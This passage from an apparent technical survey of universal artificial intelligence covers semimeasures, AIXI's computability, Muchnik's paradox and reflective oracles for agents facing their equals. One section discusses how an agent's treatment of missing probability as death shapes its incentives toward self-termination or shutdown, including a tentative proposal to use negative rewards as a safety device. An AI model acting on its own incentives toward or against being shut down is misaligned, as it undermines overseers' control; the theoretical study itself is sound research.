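We can restate the result in terms of program length. Just as the even complexity measures the shortest program for the percepts, the *odd complexity* measures the shortest program for the actions. Bauwens compares the history to a play for two actors. Each has to memorise only their own lines and can rely on hearing the other's. One would expect the two parts together to take about as much memorising as the whole script, yet actors often find it no harder to learn the entire play. On ω the two parts together exceed the whole by at least ½ log_2(4/3), or about 0.21, bits for each bit of the history, apart from a logarithmic term. (Bauwens and Marchenko quote log_2(4/3) per bit, but in the original theorem that is the excess per pair of bits.)

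Alice can do better with a different opening. She puts 1/9 on each of 00 and 10 and waits until Bob has beaten both. She then puts 4/9 on percept 1 after whichever action Bob's policy currently gives less weight. By Cauchy's inequality, Bob could beat this too only if his probabilities added up to more than one. Alice's weights total 2/3, so she gains a factor of 3/2 per cycle, and the excess rises to about 0.292 bits per bit.

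It is at most 1/2, apart from a constant, because one actor can learn the whole script while the other memorises half of its bits. Bauwens lowers this limit slightly below 1/2, to about 0.491 according to a numerical search. The exact maximum is unknown. Bob can win a single cycle if Alice's total is below 2/3, but Bauwens found no way to chain Bob's winning strategies over many cycles.

The excess can also be nearly as large as the complexity of the whole history. For every ε > 0, Bauwens constructs a sequence on which the odd and even complexities are each at least 1 − ε times the complexity of the whole history, once the history is long enough. Neither can exceed the complexity of the whole by more than a constant, so their sum is at most twice that complexity, up to a constant.

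In this version of the game, Alice's first weight is tiny, 2^(-20) for ε = 0.1. If neither of Bob's factors exceeds 2^(-18), his product is at most 2^(-36), which gives him a code length (the negative base-2 logarithm) of at least 36 bits, compared with Alice's 20. If one factor exceeds 2^(-18), Alice puts nearly all her remaining weight, 1 − 2^(-19), on a history where that factor must be less than 1 − 2^(-18). Both code lengths are then small, but Bob's is again about twice as large. In terms of prediction, the logarithmic loss of ξ on the percepts alone is then almost as large as M's loss on the percepts and actions combined.

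The excess depends on the order of the action and percept within each cycle. In the first game, the percept on ω is 1 exactly when Alice had to make a second move. If the percept is 1, we can run the estimates of ζ and ξ until one of them forces that move, which tells us the action. If the percept is 0, the action is 0. A fixed program can therefore recover every action from the earlier history and the *next* percept. If we swap the two bits in each pair so that the percept comes first, the excess disappears, because the part for the actions shrinks to a constant and the part for the percepts is as long as the whole script, up to a logarithmic term.

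Bauwens relates this to inferring causes from paired measurements, for example from two brain regions, when the instruments are too slow to show which member of a pair came first. He suggests preferring the order with the smaller sum of the two complexities. Shannon's information measures can't distinguish the orders without a time delay, because two variables carry the same amount of information about each other. But he warns that his example relies heavily on shortest descriptions being incomputable.

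### Two honest referees

An older result, which Andrej Muchnik found in 2003, implies that the product does not dominate M. *Algorithmic randomness and splitting of supermartingales* (Muchnik, 2008) is about gamblers who bet on the bits of a sequence. Before each bit, a gambler divides the current capital between 0 and 1 and may throw some away. The stake on the correct bit doubles, and the other is lost. A sequence is *Martin-Löf random* if no gambler whose capital a program can approximate from below gets unboundedly rich on it.

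Each universal semimeasure corresponds to a best gambler, up to a constant factor. After t cycles, the best gambler who may bet on every bit has capital 4^t · M(h). Among gamblers who see every bit, the best who bets only on percepts has 2^t · ξ(h), and the best who bets only on actions has 2^t · ζ(h). Muchnik proves that on some sequence the first gambler's capital is unbounded while the capital of the other two stays bounded, so the ratio of M to ζ·ξ is also unbounded.

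He presents the result as a paradox about two referees who toss a coin on alternate days. The combined record may not be random even if nobody can win by betting on either referee's tosses alone, with full knowledge of all earlier tosses. The lack of randomness then can't be attributed to either referee.

The paradox disappears for computable strategies, for the same reason that computable semimeasures can be divided. One gambler copies the original strategy's proportions on odd days and bets nothing on even days, and another does the opposite. The original's growth is the product of theirs, so if the original multiplies its capital by 100, at least one of the two gamblers multiplies theirs by at least 10.

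Muchnik's proof needs more care than the game about products, because the capital of each of the player's two opponents, the one-sided gamblers, must stay bounded separately. In each round, either the player gains a small factor while neither opponent gains anything, or the player gains a factor of 3/2 while the opponents gain little. Each round lasts a set number of bits, and that number rises by two after a win of the second kind, which roughly halves the percentage the opponents can gain the next time. Over infinitely many rounds, each opponent can multiply its capital by at most about 2.4, while the player's capital grows without limit.

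A theorem by Michiel van Lambalgen shows that the ban on looking ahead is essential. If nobody can win by betting on the odd bits even when given all the even bits, including later ones, and the same holds with the roles exchanged, then the whole sequence is random. The chronological condition rules out access to later bits.

*Aspects of Muchnik's paradox in restricted betting* (Barmpalias and Liu, 2022) constructs such a sequence that is regular enough for a program to always narrow the next pair of bits to at most three of the four possibilities. M(h) is then at least a constant times 3^(-n) after n cycles, while ξ and ζ each assign at most a constant times 2^(-n). So ξ predicts the percepts, and ζ the actions, no better than if they were coin tosses.

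Excluding one pair in four need not help either gambler, because the program lists the possible pairs gradually. A gambler who knew that 10 was impossible could bet on percept 1 after every action 1. But the program starts with 00 and 10 and adds a third pair, either 01 or 11, only if the gamblers' combined capital rises above its starting level on both 00 and 10. A gambler can't know whether a third pair will appear, and the two together have gained nothing on any pair the program adds.

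Barmpalias and Liu show that this has a limit. If infinitely many initial segments of the history have descriptions shorter than some fixed fraction, below one half, of their length, both one-sided gamblers can win. A gambler who bets only on percepts sets aside 2^(-length/2) for each string that has a description shorter than half its length. These amounts add up to at most 1. The gambler stakes each amount on the percepts of its string, doubling it with every correct percept, so that the amount reaches 1 at the end of the string. If infinitely many of these strings are initial segments of the actual history, the gambler's capital grows without limit.

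### Limited memory

The failure comes from quantities that a program can approximate but not compute, so it should disappear when we limit the programs' resources. Bauwens and Marchenko prove this for memory. Suppose the shortest program that prints a given n-bit history using s cells of memory has k bits. With s + 6n cells plus a constant, the odd and even complexities add up to at most k plus a term of order log s + log n.

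The proof replaces M with a count. For each string y, let Q(y) be the number of n-bit continuations of y with memory-limited complexity at most k, divided by 2^(k+1). With a memory limit, a program can decide which strings qualify, so it can calculate Q exactly. Dividing values of Q then gives a policy and an environment, each of which yields a short program that needs only a little extra memory. The log s term is necessary because without it, we could let s grow without limit and get a bound for programs with no memory limit, which would contradict Bauwens's theorem.

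A time limit would not have the same effect. Suppose the first speaker gives the product of two large primes and the second replies with the primes. A program for the whole dialogue can store the primes and multiply them. A program for the reply alone receives the product but must either factor it, which may take too long, or store one of the primes. According to Bauwens and Marchenko, a time-limited version of their theorem would contradict the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

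### Does ξ dominate env(M)?

We have seen that env(M) does not dominate ξ. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that ξ does not dominate env(M) either, because env(M) uses actions as evidence, which should sometimes improve its predictions. No proof or refutation seems to have appeared since. But Bauwens's theorem settles at least one case of the conjecture, though neither paper mentions this.

On the first n cycles of ω, M exceeds a constant times (4/3)^n · ζ·ξ. Dividing M into its halves gives

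[pol(M)(h) / ζ(h)] · [env(M)(h) / ξ(h)] ≥ c · (4/3)^n.

The two ratios can't both stay bounded. If the second is unbounded, ξ does not dominate env(M), and the conjecture holds for M. In the remaining case, only the first is unbounded, so ζ does not dominate pol(M), but ξ might still dominate env(M).

In that case, let actions and percepts be bits, and shift everything by one place. For a first bit b and any string x, define

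M'(bx) = M(x)/2.

M' is still universal. If we fix the first bit of any lower semicomputable semimeasure ν, we get a lower semicomputable semimeasure on x, which M dominates. There are only two possible first bits, so one constant works for both.

The shift moves M's action positions to percept positions, so env(M')(bx) = pol(M)(x). Similarly, for a fixed b, ξ(bx) is a lower semicomputable policy as a function of x, and ζ dominates it. If ξ dominated env(M'), ζ would therefore dominate pol(M), which contradicts our assumption. So the conjecture holds for M or for M'.

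Wyeth and Hutter define M as a weighted sum over all lower semicomputable semimeasures. Not every universal semimeasure has that form, but M' does for a suitable value on the empty string. For each ν, the sum for M contains one term with the first bit of ν fixed at 0 and another with it fixed at 1. We can split off a small computable weight for every ν from these terms. The remainder is a multiple of another lower semicomputable semimeasure, which receives the rest of the weight. By the theorem of Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, M' also arises from coin flips on some universal machine, so the failure on the copy environment occurs for that machine too. So for at least one universal mixture, neither ξ nor the environment obtained from the mixture dominates the other.

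That environment can't be lower semicomputable. If it were, it would be one of the environments in ξ's sum, and ξ would dominate it, which ξ does not. So env can map even a universal semimeasure to an environment that isn't lower semicomputable, as it did with the semimeasure built from the halting problem.

With the better of Alice's two strategies, the product of the ratios grows like (3/2)^n, so one ratio must reach the square root of that, (3/2)^(n/2), infinitely often. At those points, the environment obtained from M or M' has a total logarithmic loss on the percepts about 0.29 bits per cycle lower than ξ's, apart from a constant. This is consistent with the prediction bounds for ξ, which compare it only with environments in its own class.

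The argument does not show that the conjecture holds for every M. Any two universal semimeasures agree on whole histories up to a constant factor, but they may divide the loss differently between actions and percepts. One might have one more bit of loss than the other on each action and one bit less on the percept that follows. After n cycles the two would still be close on the whole history, but the probabilities their environments assign to the percepts would differ by a factor of 2^n.

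## What does the missing probability mean, and can it be restored?

The probabilities that ξ gives to the possible next percepts never add up to one. Like the mixtures over sequences that Wood and colleagues studied, ξ loses at least a share c · 2^(-K(n)) of its value after every history of n cycles, whatever the agent does next. The loss can also depend on the action, because some environments stop only after a particular one. For an environment ν, the probability deficit after history h and action a is

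L_ν(ha) = 1 − Σ_e ν(e | ha).

In sequence prediction, the deficit doesn't affect which next symbol is most probable, because rescaling the probabilities to sum to one multiplies them all by the same factor. But an agent compares percepts after different actions, and each action has its own deficit, so how we treat the deficit can change which action looks best.

Suppose an agent acts once and the percept is its reward. Action 0 earns 1 or 0 with probability 1/2 each. Action 1 earns 1 with probability 0.4, and otherwise the environment outputs nothing. If the missing probability contributes zero reward, action 0 is better, with an expected reward of 0.5 against 0.4. If we instead rescale the probabilities after each action to sum to 1, action 1 is better, because its expected reward rises to 1 while action 0 stays at 0.5. Action 1 would still have value 1 if its percept arrived with probability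 0.001, because the rescaled probabilities don't depend on how much probability was missing.

### The deficit as death

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the probability that the agent dies. A policy chooses an action only after a complete history, so an agent that receives no percept can never act again.

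Death can also be modelled explicitly by adding a death percept to the environment. The percept's probability is the missing probability, L_ν(ha), and once it occurs it repeats forever with reward 0. Every policy has the same value in this environment as in the original. An agent that plans with a semimeasure therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, even if its designer never chose that number.

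Whether the implicit reward of 0 for death is good or bad depends on the other rewards. If we subtract 1 from every reward in the example, action 0 has value −0.5. Action 1 now gets 0 whether or not a percept arrives, so its value is 0 and the agent prefers it. In an environment that never stops, subtracting a constant from all rewards changes no decision because it lowers every policy's value equally. Here it can change decisions because the reward for death stays at 0 while the others fall.

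Martin and colleagues prove a general version for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are non-negative and some action has positive value, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would terminate itself once it became capable enough, but they concede that such an agent would be dangerous in its own way. The device would also work only if the probability missing from the agent's model matched the real chance of being shut down.

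That match is doubtful for an agent that learns. As we saw with the environment that returns 1 or stops, every cycle the agent survives favours the hypothesis that the percepts will never end. If the true risk is 0.1 per cycle, 100 cycles of survival favour that hypothesis by a factor of about 38,000, although the risk has not changed. Only the agent's death, which the agent never observes, could count against it. Martin and colleagues prove that if the true environment is computable, the deficit of ξ tends to zero along almost every infinite history, whether or not the environment is safe.

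The agent may still believe that other actions would kill it. Suppose action 0 is always safe and action 1 is a jump off a cliff, after which no percept arrives. An agent that expects this and has non-negative rewards will keep playing 0, so it never tests this belief. The deficit shrinks for actions the agent takes but may remain large for those it avoids, where the choice of how to treat the deficit matters most.

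On the death reading, each semimeasure literally describes a world that may end for the agent. We also have to assign a value to ending, and the default of 0 is a substantive choice. We can make that choice explicit by giving the death percept its own reward, which then changes with the other rewards when we shift or rescale them.

The deficit of ξ may have little to do with danger. The guaranteed loss of c · 2^(-K(n)) is larger after 2^20 cycles than after most other numbers of cycles of similar size, because 2^20 has a shorter description. And an agent's body could be destroyed without any deficit if its percepts continued as a blank screen.

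### The deficit as ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) propose that a program that stops has failed to predict what comes next, and that the world may well go on. On this reading, the missing probability belongs to the continuations of the history so far, but we don't know how to divide it among them.

A semimeasure then represents the set of all probability measures that give each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. In the example, the chance that action 1 earns 1 could be anything from 0.4 to 1. Rescaling selects the measure at the top of this range.

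To choose an action, the agent needs a rule for dealing with the set. Wyeth and Hutter study the *Choquet integral*, which for a non-negative utility f is

∫_0^∞ ν(f ≥ b) db.

For a true measure, this integral is the ordinary expected value. For the semimeasures considered here, it equals the lowest expected value under any measure in the set. After action 1, the reward is at least b with probability 0.4 for every b between 0 and 1, so the integral is 0.4.

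If the possible rewards are non-negative and include 0, Wyeth and Hutter prove that this worst case gives every policy the same value as the death reading. The worst continuation of a history pays 0 forever, which is what death pays. On other reward scales, the two readings come apart:

| Treatment of the missing 0.6 | Values of actions 0 and 1, rewards 0 and 1 | Values of actions 0 and 1, rewards −1 and 0 |
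|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 0.5 and 0.4 | −0.5 and 0 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 0.5 and 0.4 | −0.5 and −0.6 |
| Rescaling | 0.5 and 1 | −0.5 and 0 |

Subtracting a constant from every reward shifts the worst case by the same amount, so it never changes the agent's decision. The decision does depend on which rewards count as possible. In what Wyeth and Hutter call the "perilous" environment, action 1 gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives 2 but ends the interaction half the time before the reward arrives. With weight 2^(-t) on the reward in cycle t, always playing 1 has value 1. On the death reading, always playing 2 has value 2/3. If the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst continuation gives 1 in every cycle, which raises the value of always playing 2 to 4/3. Adding 0 to the possible rewards brings that value back to 2/3, even though the environment never gives a reward of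 0.

The definition of ξ does not determine whether the missing probability represents ignorance or a chance of death. Someone who reads it as ignorance doesn't have to assign a value to death, but does need a list of possible futures and a reason to focus on the worst of them. Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, and suggest that a well-motivated normalization might be better. They also say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a chance of death.

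### Restoring the probability

Solomonoff's normalization carries over to ξ if we apply it to percepts only. Set ξ_norm(ε) = 1 and

ξ_norm(hae) = ξ_norm(h) · ξ(hae) / Σ_{e'} ξ(hae').

The sum runs over the percepts that may follow action a, so each action gets its own rescaling. The denominator is never zero, because ξ is positive on every history, and the result is a chronological measure. A single environment may have a zero denominator, as the cliff does after a jump, and its normalization is then undefined.

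Normalization preserves dominance. By the chronological condition, the denominator is at most ξ(h), so each one-step probability under ξ_norm is at least as large as under ξ. Multiplying them along the history gives

ξ_norm(h) ≥ ξ(h) ≥ w_ν · ν(h),

as Leike and Hutter also note. The prediction bounds for ξ used only dominance, so they hold for ξ_norm with the same constants. There was less to repair here than with M, which needs normalization to learn the copying rule on every action sequence.

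The drawback is that ξ_norm is not lower semicomputable, so no program can approximate it from below. The same is true of any chronological measure that dominates all computable environments. Every lower semicomputable measure is computable, but the adversarial argument that proves ξ incomputable also proves that a measure dominating all computable environments is incomputable.

ξ can belong to its own class only because some probability is missing. Any substitute with no missing probability cannot be lower semicomputable, whether it is built by normalization or by consulting something that no program can compute, such as a reflective oracle. Adding a death percept to ξ doesn't avoid the problem, because the result is also a measure that dominates all computable environments.

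Another approach would keep only the probability that belongs to infinite histories. For ordinary sequences, this gives what Leike and Hutter call the *measure mixture*, which removes the contribution of every program that prints only finitely many symbols. This is harder to extend to interaction. Suppose the first percept is a fair coin toss, and the environment stops if that percept and the second action are both 1. Histories that begin with percept 0 always go on forever, but those that begin with percept 1 do so only if the second action is 0. The probability kept for a first percept of 1 would therefore depend on the second action, which violates the chronological condition. Percept-by-percept normalization avoids this because it doesn't depend on anything after the next percept.

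Normalization makes its own assumption, that percepts that fail to arrive would have resembled those that do. In effect, it ignores the environments that stop and relies on the rest. This can help against a variant of the dogmatic prior in which the favoured environment copies ξ while the agent follows a policy π, and stops as soon as the agent deviates. If missing percepts count as 0, this threat deters the agent as effectively as hell does. After normalization it has no effect, because an environment that has stopped contributes nothing to the rescaled probabilities. (The original dogmatic prior still works, since its hell keeps returning percepts.) In the cliff example, ignoring the environments that stop is a disadvantage, because an agent planning with ξ_norm would judge the jump only by the environments in which it survives.

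### Two definitions of value

The missing probability also affects how we add up rewards. Let γ_k be the weight on the reward in cycle k, and let Γ_t be the total weight from cycle t onwards. Suppose that a policy π chooses the actions after a history h of t − 1 cycles, and write ν(e_t...e_k | h) for the probability of the next percepts under those actions. The value used so far is the *recursive* one:

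V_ν^π(h) = (1/Γ_t) · Σ_{k≥t} Σ_{e_t...e_k} γ_k r_k · ν(e_t...e_k | h).

It gets its name from an equivalent definition, in which the value after h is the expected weighted reward in the next cycle plus the expected value of what follows. Hutter's original definition for an infinite future was the *iterative* one:

W_ν^π(h) = (1/Γ_t) · lim_{m→∞} Σ_{e_t...e_m} (γ_t r_t + ... + γ_m r_m) · ν(e_t...e_m | h).

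V multiplies each reward by the probability that the agent gets far enough to receive it. W multiplies the sum of the rewards up to cycle m by the probability of reaching cycle m, and then takes the limit as m grows. If ν is a measure, the two agree, because the probabilities of the later percepts sum to one. If ν can stop, a reward received before the end counts in V but not in W.

Leike and Hutter give an example where this goes badly. Action 0 earns reward 1, and then the environment ends. Action 1 earns a small reward, say 0.01, and the environment continues forever with reward 0. An agent that maximises V plays action 0. Under W, action 0 has value 0 because no history that starts with it continues forever, so an agent that maximises W plays action 1 and receives 0.01 instead of 1.

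Leike and Hutter describe W as conditioning on surviving forever. This is apt as long as we remember that the probability of the histories that end is not redistributed to the others. If we interpret ending as death, it is as if dying cancelled every reward the agent had already earned. In an environment that stops with probability 0.1 in every cycle whatever the agent does, W is 0 for every policy, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

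Hutter's form was a natural starting point. For a fixed last cycle m, AIXI's formula multiplies the total reward by ξ(e_1...e_m || a_1...a_m), as a game-tree search would, and W extends this to an infinite future. The extension causes problems only because semimeasures allow the percept sequence to end early.

### How hard are these agents to compute?

A number is *computable* if a program can calculate it to any desired accuracy. It is *limit computable* if a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to it, even though we may never know how close the latest guess is. Lower semicomputable numbers are a special case in which the guesses never decrease. Leike and Hutter compare the guessing program to an anytime algorithm, which we can stop at any point to use its current answer. They argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, because ordinary programs can't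 converge to anything that isn't.

The next level contains numbers that a program could approach through successive estimates only if it had an oracle that decides whether any given program halts. An ordinary program can only approximate the oracle's answers, so it would need one limit nested inside another. Each further level adds an oracle that decides whether programs using the previous oracle halt.

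The one-step probabilities of ξ are quotients of lower semicomputable values, so they are limit computable, but they are not lower semicomputable. Leike gives a short proof for M, which he credits to Sterkenburg, and it also works for ξ with the actions fixed at 0. If we could approximate the one-step probabilities from below, we could start from any history and search for an extension after which percept 0 has probability above 1/2. Such an extension exists because ξ learns to predict an unbroken run of 0s. We could then append a 1 and repeat. The resulting percept sequence would be computable, so ξ should eventually predict it almost perfectly, but ξ gives each appended 1 a probability below 1/2.

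Planning adds two difficulties. First, two actions may have exactly the same value. The action with the higher estimated value may then keep changing, so the choice never settles. An agent that accepts a small loss ε can keep its current choice until another action leads by a fixed margin, so it switches only finitely often. The margin can also shrink over time at any computable rate, so Leike and Hutter don't regard the restriction to ε-optimal policies as severe.

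The second difficulty concerns the infinite future and affects only W. An environment could search for the t-th pair of twin primes in each cycle t, giving a reward of 1 if it finds the pair and searching forever if there is none. We can approximate V from below by counting the pairs found so far, because later cycles can't cancel the reward that each pair adds. But W is positive only if there are infinitely many twin primes, and no finite number of successful searches can establish that.

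These are Leike and Hutter's upper bounds for AIXI with an infinite, discounted future and non-negative rewards:

| Policy | Recursive value V | Iterative value W |
|---|---|---|
| Within ε of optimal | Limit computable | One level above |
| Exactly optimal | One level above | Two levels above |

An ε-optimal AIXI is therefore limit computable if it maximises V. For W, the known bound is one level higher, and Leike and Hutter show that for some universal machines and some ε, no ε-optimal AIXI is limit computable. If the agent maximises reward over only a fixed number of cycles, both definitions give the bounds in the column for V.

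No version of AIXI is computable. If its policy were computable, a computable environment could give reward 0 while the agent followed that policy and reward 1 forever after any deviation. AIXI would learn to expect rewards close to 0 from its own policy. But this environment would keep at least its prior weight, so the expected value of deviating would always be at least that weight. AIXI would therefore eventually deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

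Even an ε-optimal AIXI may have to solve the halting problem. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that copies ξ until a percept signals the number n. Action 0 then earns 1/2 forever. Action 1 earns 1 forever if program n halts, and otherwise the environment stops. They use a universal mixture in which, at the moment of choice, this environment has weight 4/5 and ξ has weight 1/5. If program n halts, action 1 is worth at least 0.8 and action 0 at most 0.6. If it doesn't, action 1 is worth at most 0.2 and action 0 at least 0.4. Any agent that loses less than 0.2 in value must therefore choose the better action, which reveals whether the program halts. The construction relies on missing probability because the environment can withhold its percept until the program halts.

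The treatment of the deficit also affects how we can approximate value. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if rewards are non-negative and include 0, the optimal value at the start of the agent's life is lower semicomputable. Later values may not be, because computing them requires dividing by ξ(h). But ξ(h) is the same for every available action, so the agent can compare actions without dividing. Negative rewards are a bigger problem on the death reading. If an environment gives a reward of −1 whenever it produces a percept and nothing otherwise, the estimated value falls as we better estimate the probability of a percept. On the ignorance reading, we can add a constant that makes every reward non-negative, approximate the worst case from below, and subtract the constant again.

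Normalization doesn't make ε-optimal planning any harder in this sense. Because ξ_norm is a measure, V and W are equal for it. If the weights on future rewards are computable, the agent can ignore everything beyond a computable horizon while losing at most ε/2 in value. The remaining calculation is finite and uses limit computable probabilities, so an ε-optimal agent for ξ_norm is limit computable too.

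## Can the class include environments that contain agents of the same kind?

The prediction bounds for ξ cover lower semicomputable environments. An environment that contains another agent planning with ξ may fall outside this class, because choosing that agent's actions is harder than approximating any environment in the class. In a guessing game, an opponent that could compute ξ's forecasts would play like the earlier environment that always returns the bit with the lower probability under ξ.

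The prior here lacks what the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer named a *grain of truth* in 1993. A player's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive weight to the strategies the other players actually use. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies of players who are uncertain which strategies in the class they face.

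*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. Whatever weights a player gives to these strategies, the best reply is also in the class. But if we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may no longer be in the class.

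More computing power doesn't help by itself. Programs with a halting oracle can compute ξ's forecasts to any accuracy, so the enlarged class includes environments that contain an ε-optimal AIXI. But the enlarged class has its own universal mixture. If a program with the halting oracle could compute that mixture's forecasts, it could always output a bit to which the mixture gives probability of about 1/2 or less. The mixture would then predict badly forever in an environment from its own class, which a universal mixture can't do. So these programs can't compute the new forecasts, and an agent that plans with those forecasts may again fall outside the class. Kusum points out that the same problem arises with every deterministic oracle.

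### An oracle that may toss a coin

This argument depends on a program that gets a definite answer about a forecast and then does the opposite. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) avoid the contradiction by using an oracle that may answer at random.

The machines here can toss coins and query the oracle. After a history h, a machine T outputs 1 with probability T(1 | h) and 0 with probability T(0 | h). These probabilities may sum to less than one, because T may run forever. Each query is a question of the form "Does machine T output 1 after history h with probability greater than p?", where p is a fraction. T may itself query the same oracle.

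Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, call an oracle *reflective* if every T and h have a threshold q with

T(1 | h) ≤ q ≤ 1 − T(0 | h),

such that the oracle answers yes if p < q and no if p > q. If p = q, it may answer at random, with any probability of a yes.

A machine can ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always output 0, so the correct answer would be no. If it always answered no, the machine would always output 1, so the correct answer would be yes. The oracle must therefore answer randomly, which it can do only if that probability is exactly 1/2. Since the machine outputs 1 only when the answer is no, the oracle must answer yes and no with equal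 probability.

A fixed-point theorem shows that answers to all queries can be consistent at once. The proof doesn't give a way to find them, but Leike and colleagues give a program whose provisional answers converge to a reflective oracle. At stage k, the program answers the first k queries with probabilities rounded to multiples of 2^(-k), and checks these answers by running each machine for k steps. If it can't extend its earlier answers consistently, it backtracks. The answers eventually settle because each stage has finitely many options and, since a reflective oracle exists, at least one branch never fails.

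A reflective oracle is not a halting oracle. Let T output 1 if a certain program halts, and otherwise run forever. If the program halts, the oracle must answer yes for every p below 1. If it doesn't, T outputs 0 and 1 with probability 0 each, so q may be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the oracle may still answer yes.

The threshold also restores lost probability. After action 1, the faulty copier returns 1 with probability 1/2, returns 0 with probability 1/4, and otherwise breaks. For a machine that simulates it, q must be between 1/2 and 3/4. The *completed* environment returns 1 with probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q, so a percept always arrives. Normalization would give 2/3 and 1/3, but completion may divide the missing quarter in any way, and two machines for the same faulty copier may have different completions.

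### A universal measure inside its own class

Given a reflective oracle O, we define the *reflective class* as the set of completed environments of all machines. Each member is a chronological measure, because completion yields a measure even for machines that sometimes fail. We can therefore list the class by listing the machines, without any trimming. The class includes every computable environment that never stops responding.

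Any machine with access to O can compute a member's one-step probability q by binary search. It first queries O at p = 1/2, then at 1/4 or 3/4, and so on, and after ten queries it has determined q to within about a thousandth. If it queries q itself, the answer may be random, but the search converges to q whichever answer it gets. For larger alphabets, Wyeth and colleagues use one threshold for each symbol and require the thresholds to sum to one. They also give actions and percepts separate types, so that the same oracle completes policies as well as environments.

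To build a universal member, we start with the weighted sum of all the measures ν in the class. As before, the sum itself is easy to approximate from below, but its one-step probabilities involve division by another such sum. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this with a machine Q that refers to its own completion, ξ^O. After history h and action a, Q outputs percept e with probability

Q(e | ha) = Σ_ν w_ν · ν(hae) / ξ^O(h).

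Q contains its own source code, so it can find the denominator by querying the oracle about itself. This isn't circular, because h is shorter than the history Q is extending.

We can prove dominance one cycle at a time. At the root, ξ^O(ε) = 1 is at least the sum of the weights. If ξ^O(h) is at least Σ_ν w_ν · ν(h), then Q's probabilities sum to at most one. Completion can only raise each of them, so

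ξ^O(hae) ≥ ξ^O(h) · Q(e | ha) = Σ_ν w_ν · ν(hae).

ξ^O therefore belongs to the reflective class and dominates every member. Putting ξ(hae) in place of the sum gives a member of the class that is at least as large as ξ on every history. So ξ^O also dominates ξ, and through it every environment in Hutter's class.

The class now contains a counterpart of the environment that defeated ξ: a machine that queries the oracle about ξ^O's forecast and returns the less probable bit. Suppose this environment has weight 2^(-100). Whenever the forecast differs from 1/2, the returned bit is certain and ξ^O's loss on it is more than one bit. The expected total relative entropy is at most 100 bits, so the expected number of such cycles is below 100. In all other cycles the forecast is exactly 1/2, and the oracle's random answer determines the next bit.

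### Agents that face their equals

An agent also has to choose actions, and for an exactly optimal agent, ties between actions were an obstacle to computation. A reflective oracle removes it. Suppose there are two actions, with values V(0) and V(1) between 0 and 1 in some environment of the class. With the oracle, a machine can compute both values to any accuracy, provided that it can also compute the weights on future rewards. It can therefore output 1 with probability

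½ · (1 + V(1) − V(0)).

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, and plays 1 after a yes and 0 after a no. If action 1 has value 0.7 and action 0 has value 0.5, the probability is 0.6 and the answer is yes. If the values are equal, the answer may be random, but both actions are optimal.

The Bayes-optimal policy for ξ^O is therefore computable with O, and an environment that contains an agent following this policy is in the class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein published this solution in 2016. Leike writes in his thesis that the environment may contain "other Bayesian agents of equal power". Each agent's percepts come from an environment with positive weight, so the earlier bound on the total relative entropy applies to each agent, even though they are all learning about one another.

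What the agents learn to do depends on what they know about the game. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone, and in an ε-Nash equilibrium no player can gain more than ε by doing so. Kalai and Lehrer proved that Bayesian players of an infinitely repeated game eventually play almost as in an ε-Nash equilibrium if each player knows their own payoffs and has a prior that contains a grain of truth. The 2016 paper claimed this result for the reflective class. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of its three authors, say that the paper did not state the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem quite correctly and did not prove it. They supply a proof in which each player uses a universal policy ζ^O as the prior for every opponent.

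One example is matching pennies, in which two players each show a side of a coin, one winning if the sides match and the other if they differ. If the players care almost only about the next round, they end up showing each side about half the time. Bayesian decision theory does not require a player to randomise, but in the reflective class the randomness can come from the oracle's answers when two actions have exactly the same value.

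Earlier work by John Nachbar seemed to rule out such a class, but the reflective class violates one of his conditions. For every policy that randomises, the condition requires the class to contain a deterministic policy whose actions always have at least some fixed positive probability under the randomising one. A counterexample is the policy that, in cycle t, queries the oracle for what the t-th machine on the list would do and plays the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is somewhere on the list, and in the cycle matching its position it takes an action that has probability zero under this policy.

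If the players don't know the game, good predictions may again lead to poor rewards. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* gives an example with dogmatic priors in matching pennies. One player follows a fixed sequence and the other always shows the same side, because each expects hell if it deviates. They predict each other well, yet at least one would gain by changing strategy.

If a player uses Thompson sampling in any computable game, known or unknown, the probability that their policy is within ε of the best reply also tends to one. As with a single agent, the policy is this close only from the current history onwards. Wyeth and colleagues also require the prior weights to be computable and sum to one. Weights of 2^(-K(ν)) sum to less than one, so drawing an environment at random with them may fail.

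### Whole histories again

The oracle also settles the relation between a prior over whole histories and a prior over environments. Let M^O be a universal measure on histories, built in the same way as ξ^O. Machines can compute its conditional probabilities with O, so env(M^O) is in the reflective class of environments and pol(M^O) is in the corresponding class of policies. ξ^O dominates the first and ζ^O the second. Their product ζ^O · ξ^O is itself a reflective measure on histories, so M^O dominates it. For some constants c and C above 0,

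c · ζ^O(h) · ξ^O(h) ≤ M^O(h) ≤ C · ζ^O(h) · ξ^O(h).

The upper bound is the one that fails for M without an oracle.

env(M^O) also dominates every environment ν in the class. The argument that failed for M works here, because a machine with O can simulate the hypothesis ρ that takes its action probabilities from M^O and its percept probabilities from ν. M^O therefore dominates ρ, and so env(M^O) ≥ c_ν · ν for some constant c_ν > 0. In the copy environment, env(M^O) therefore has a finite total logarithmic loss that no sequence of actions can exceed.

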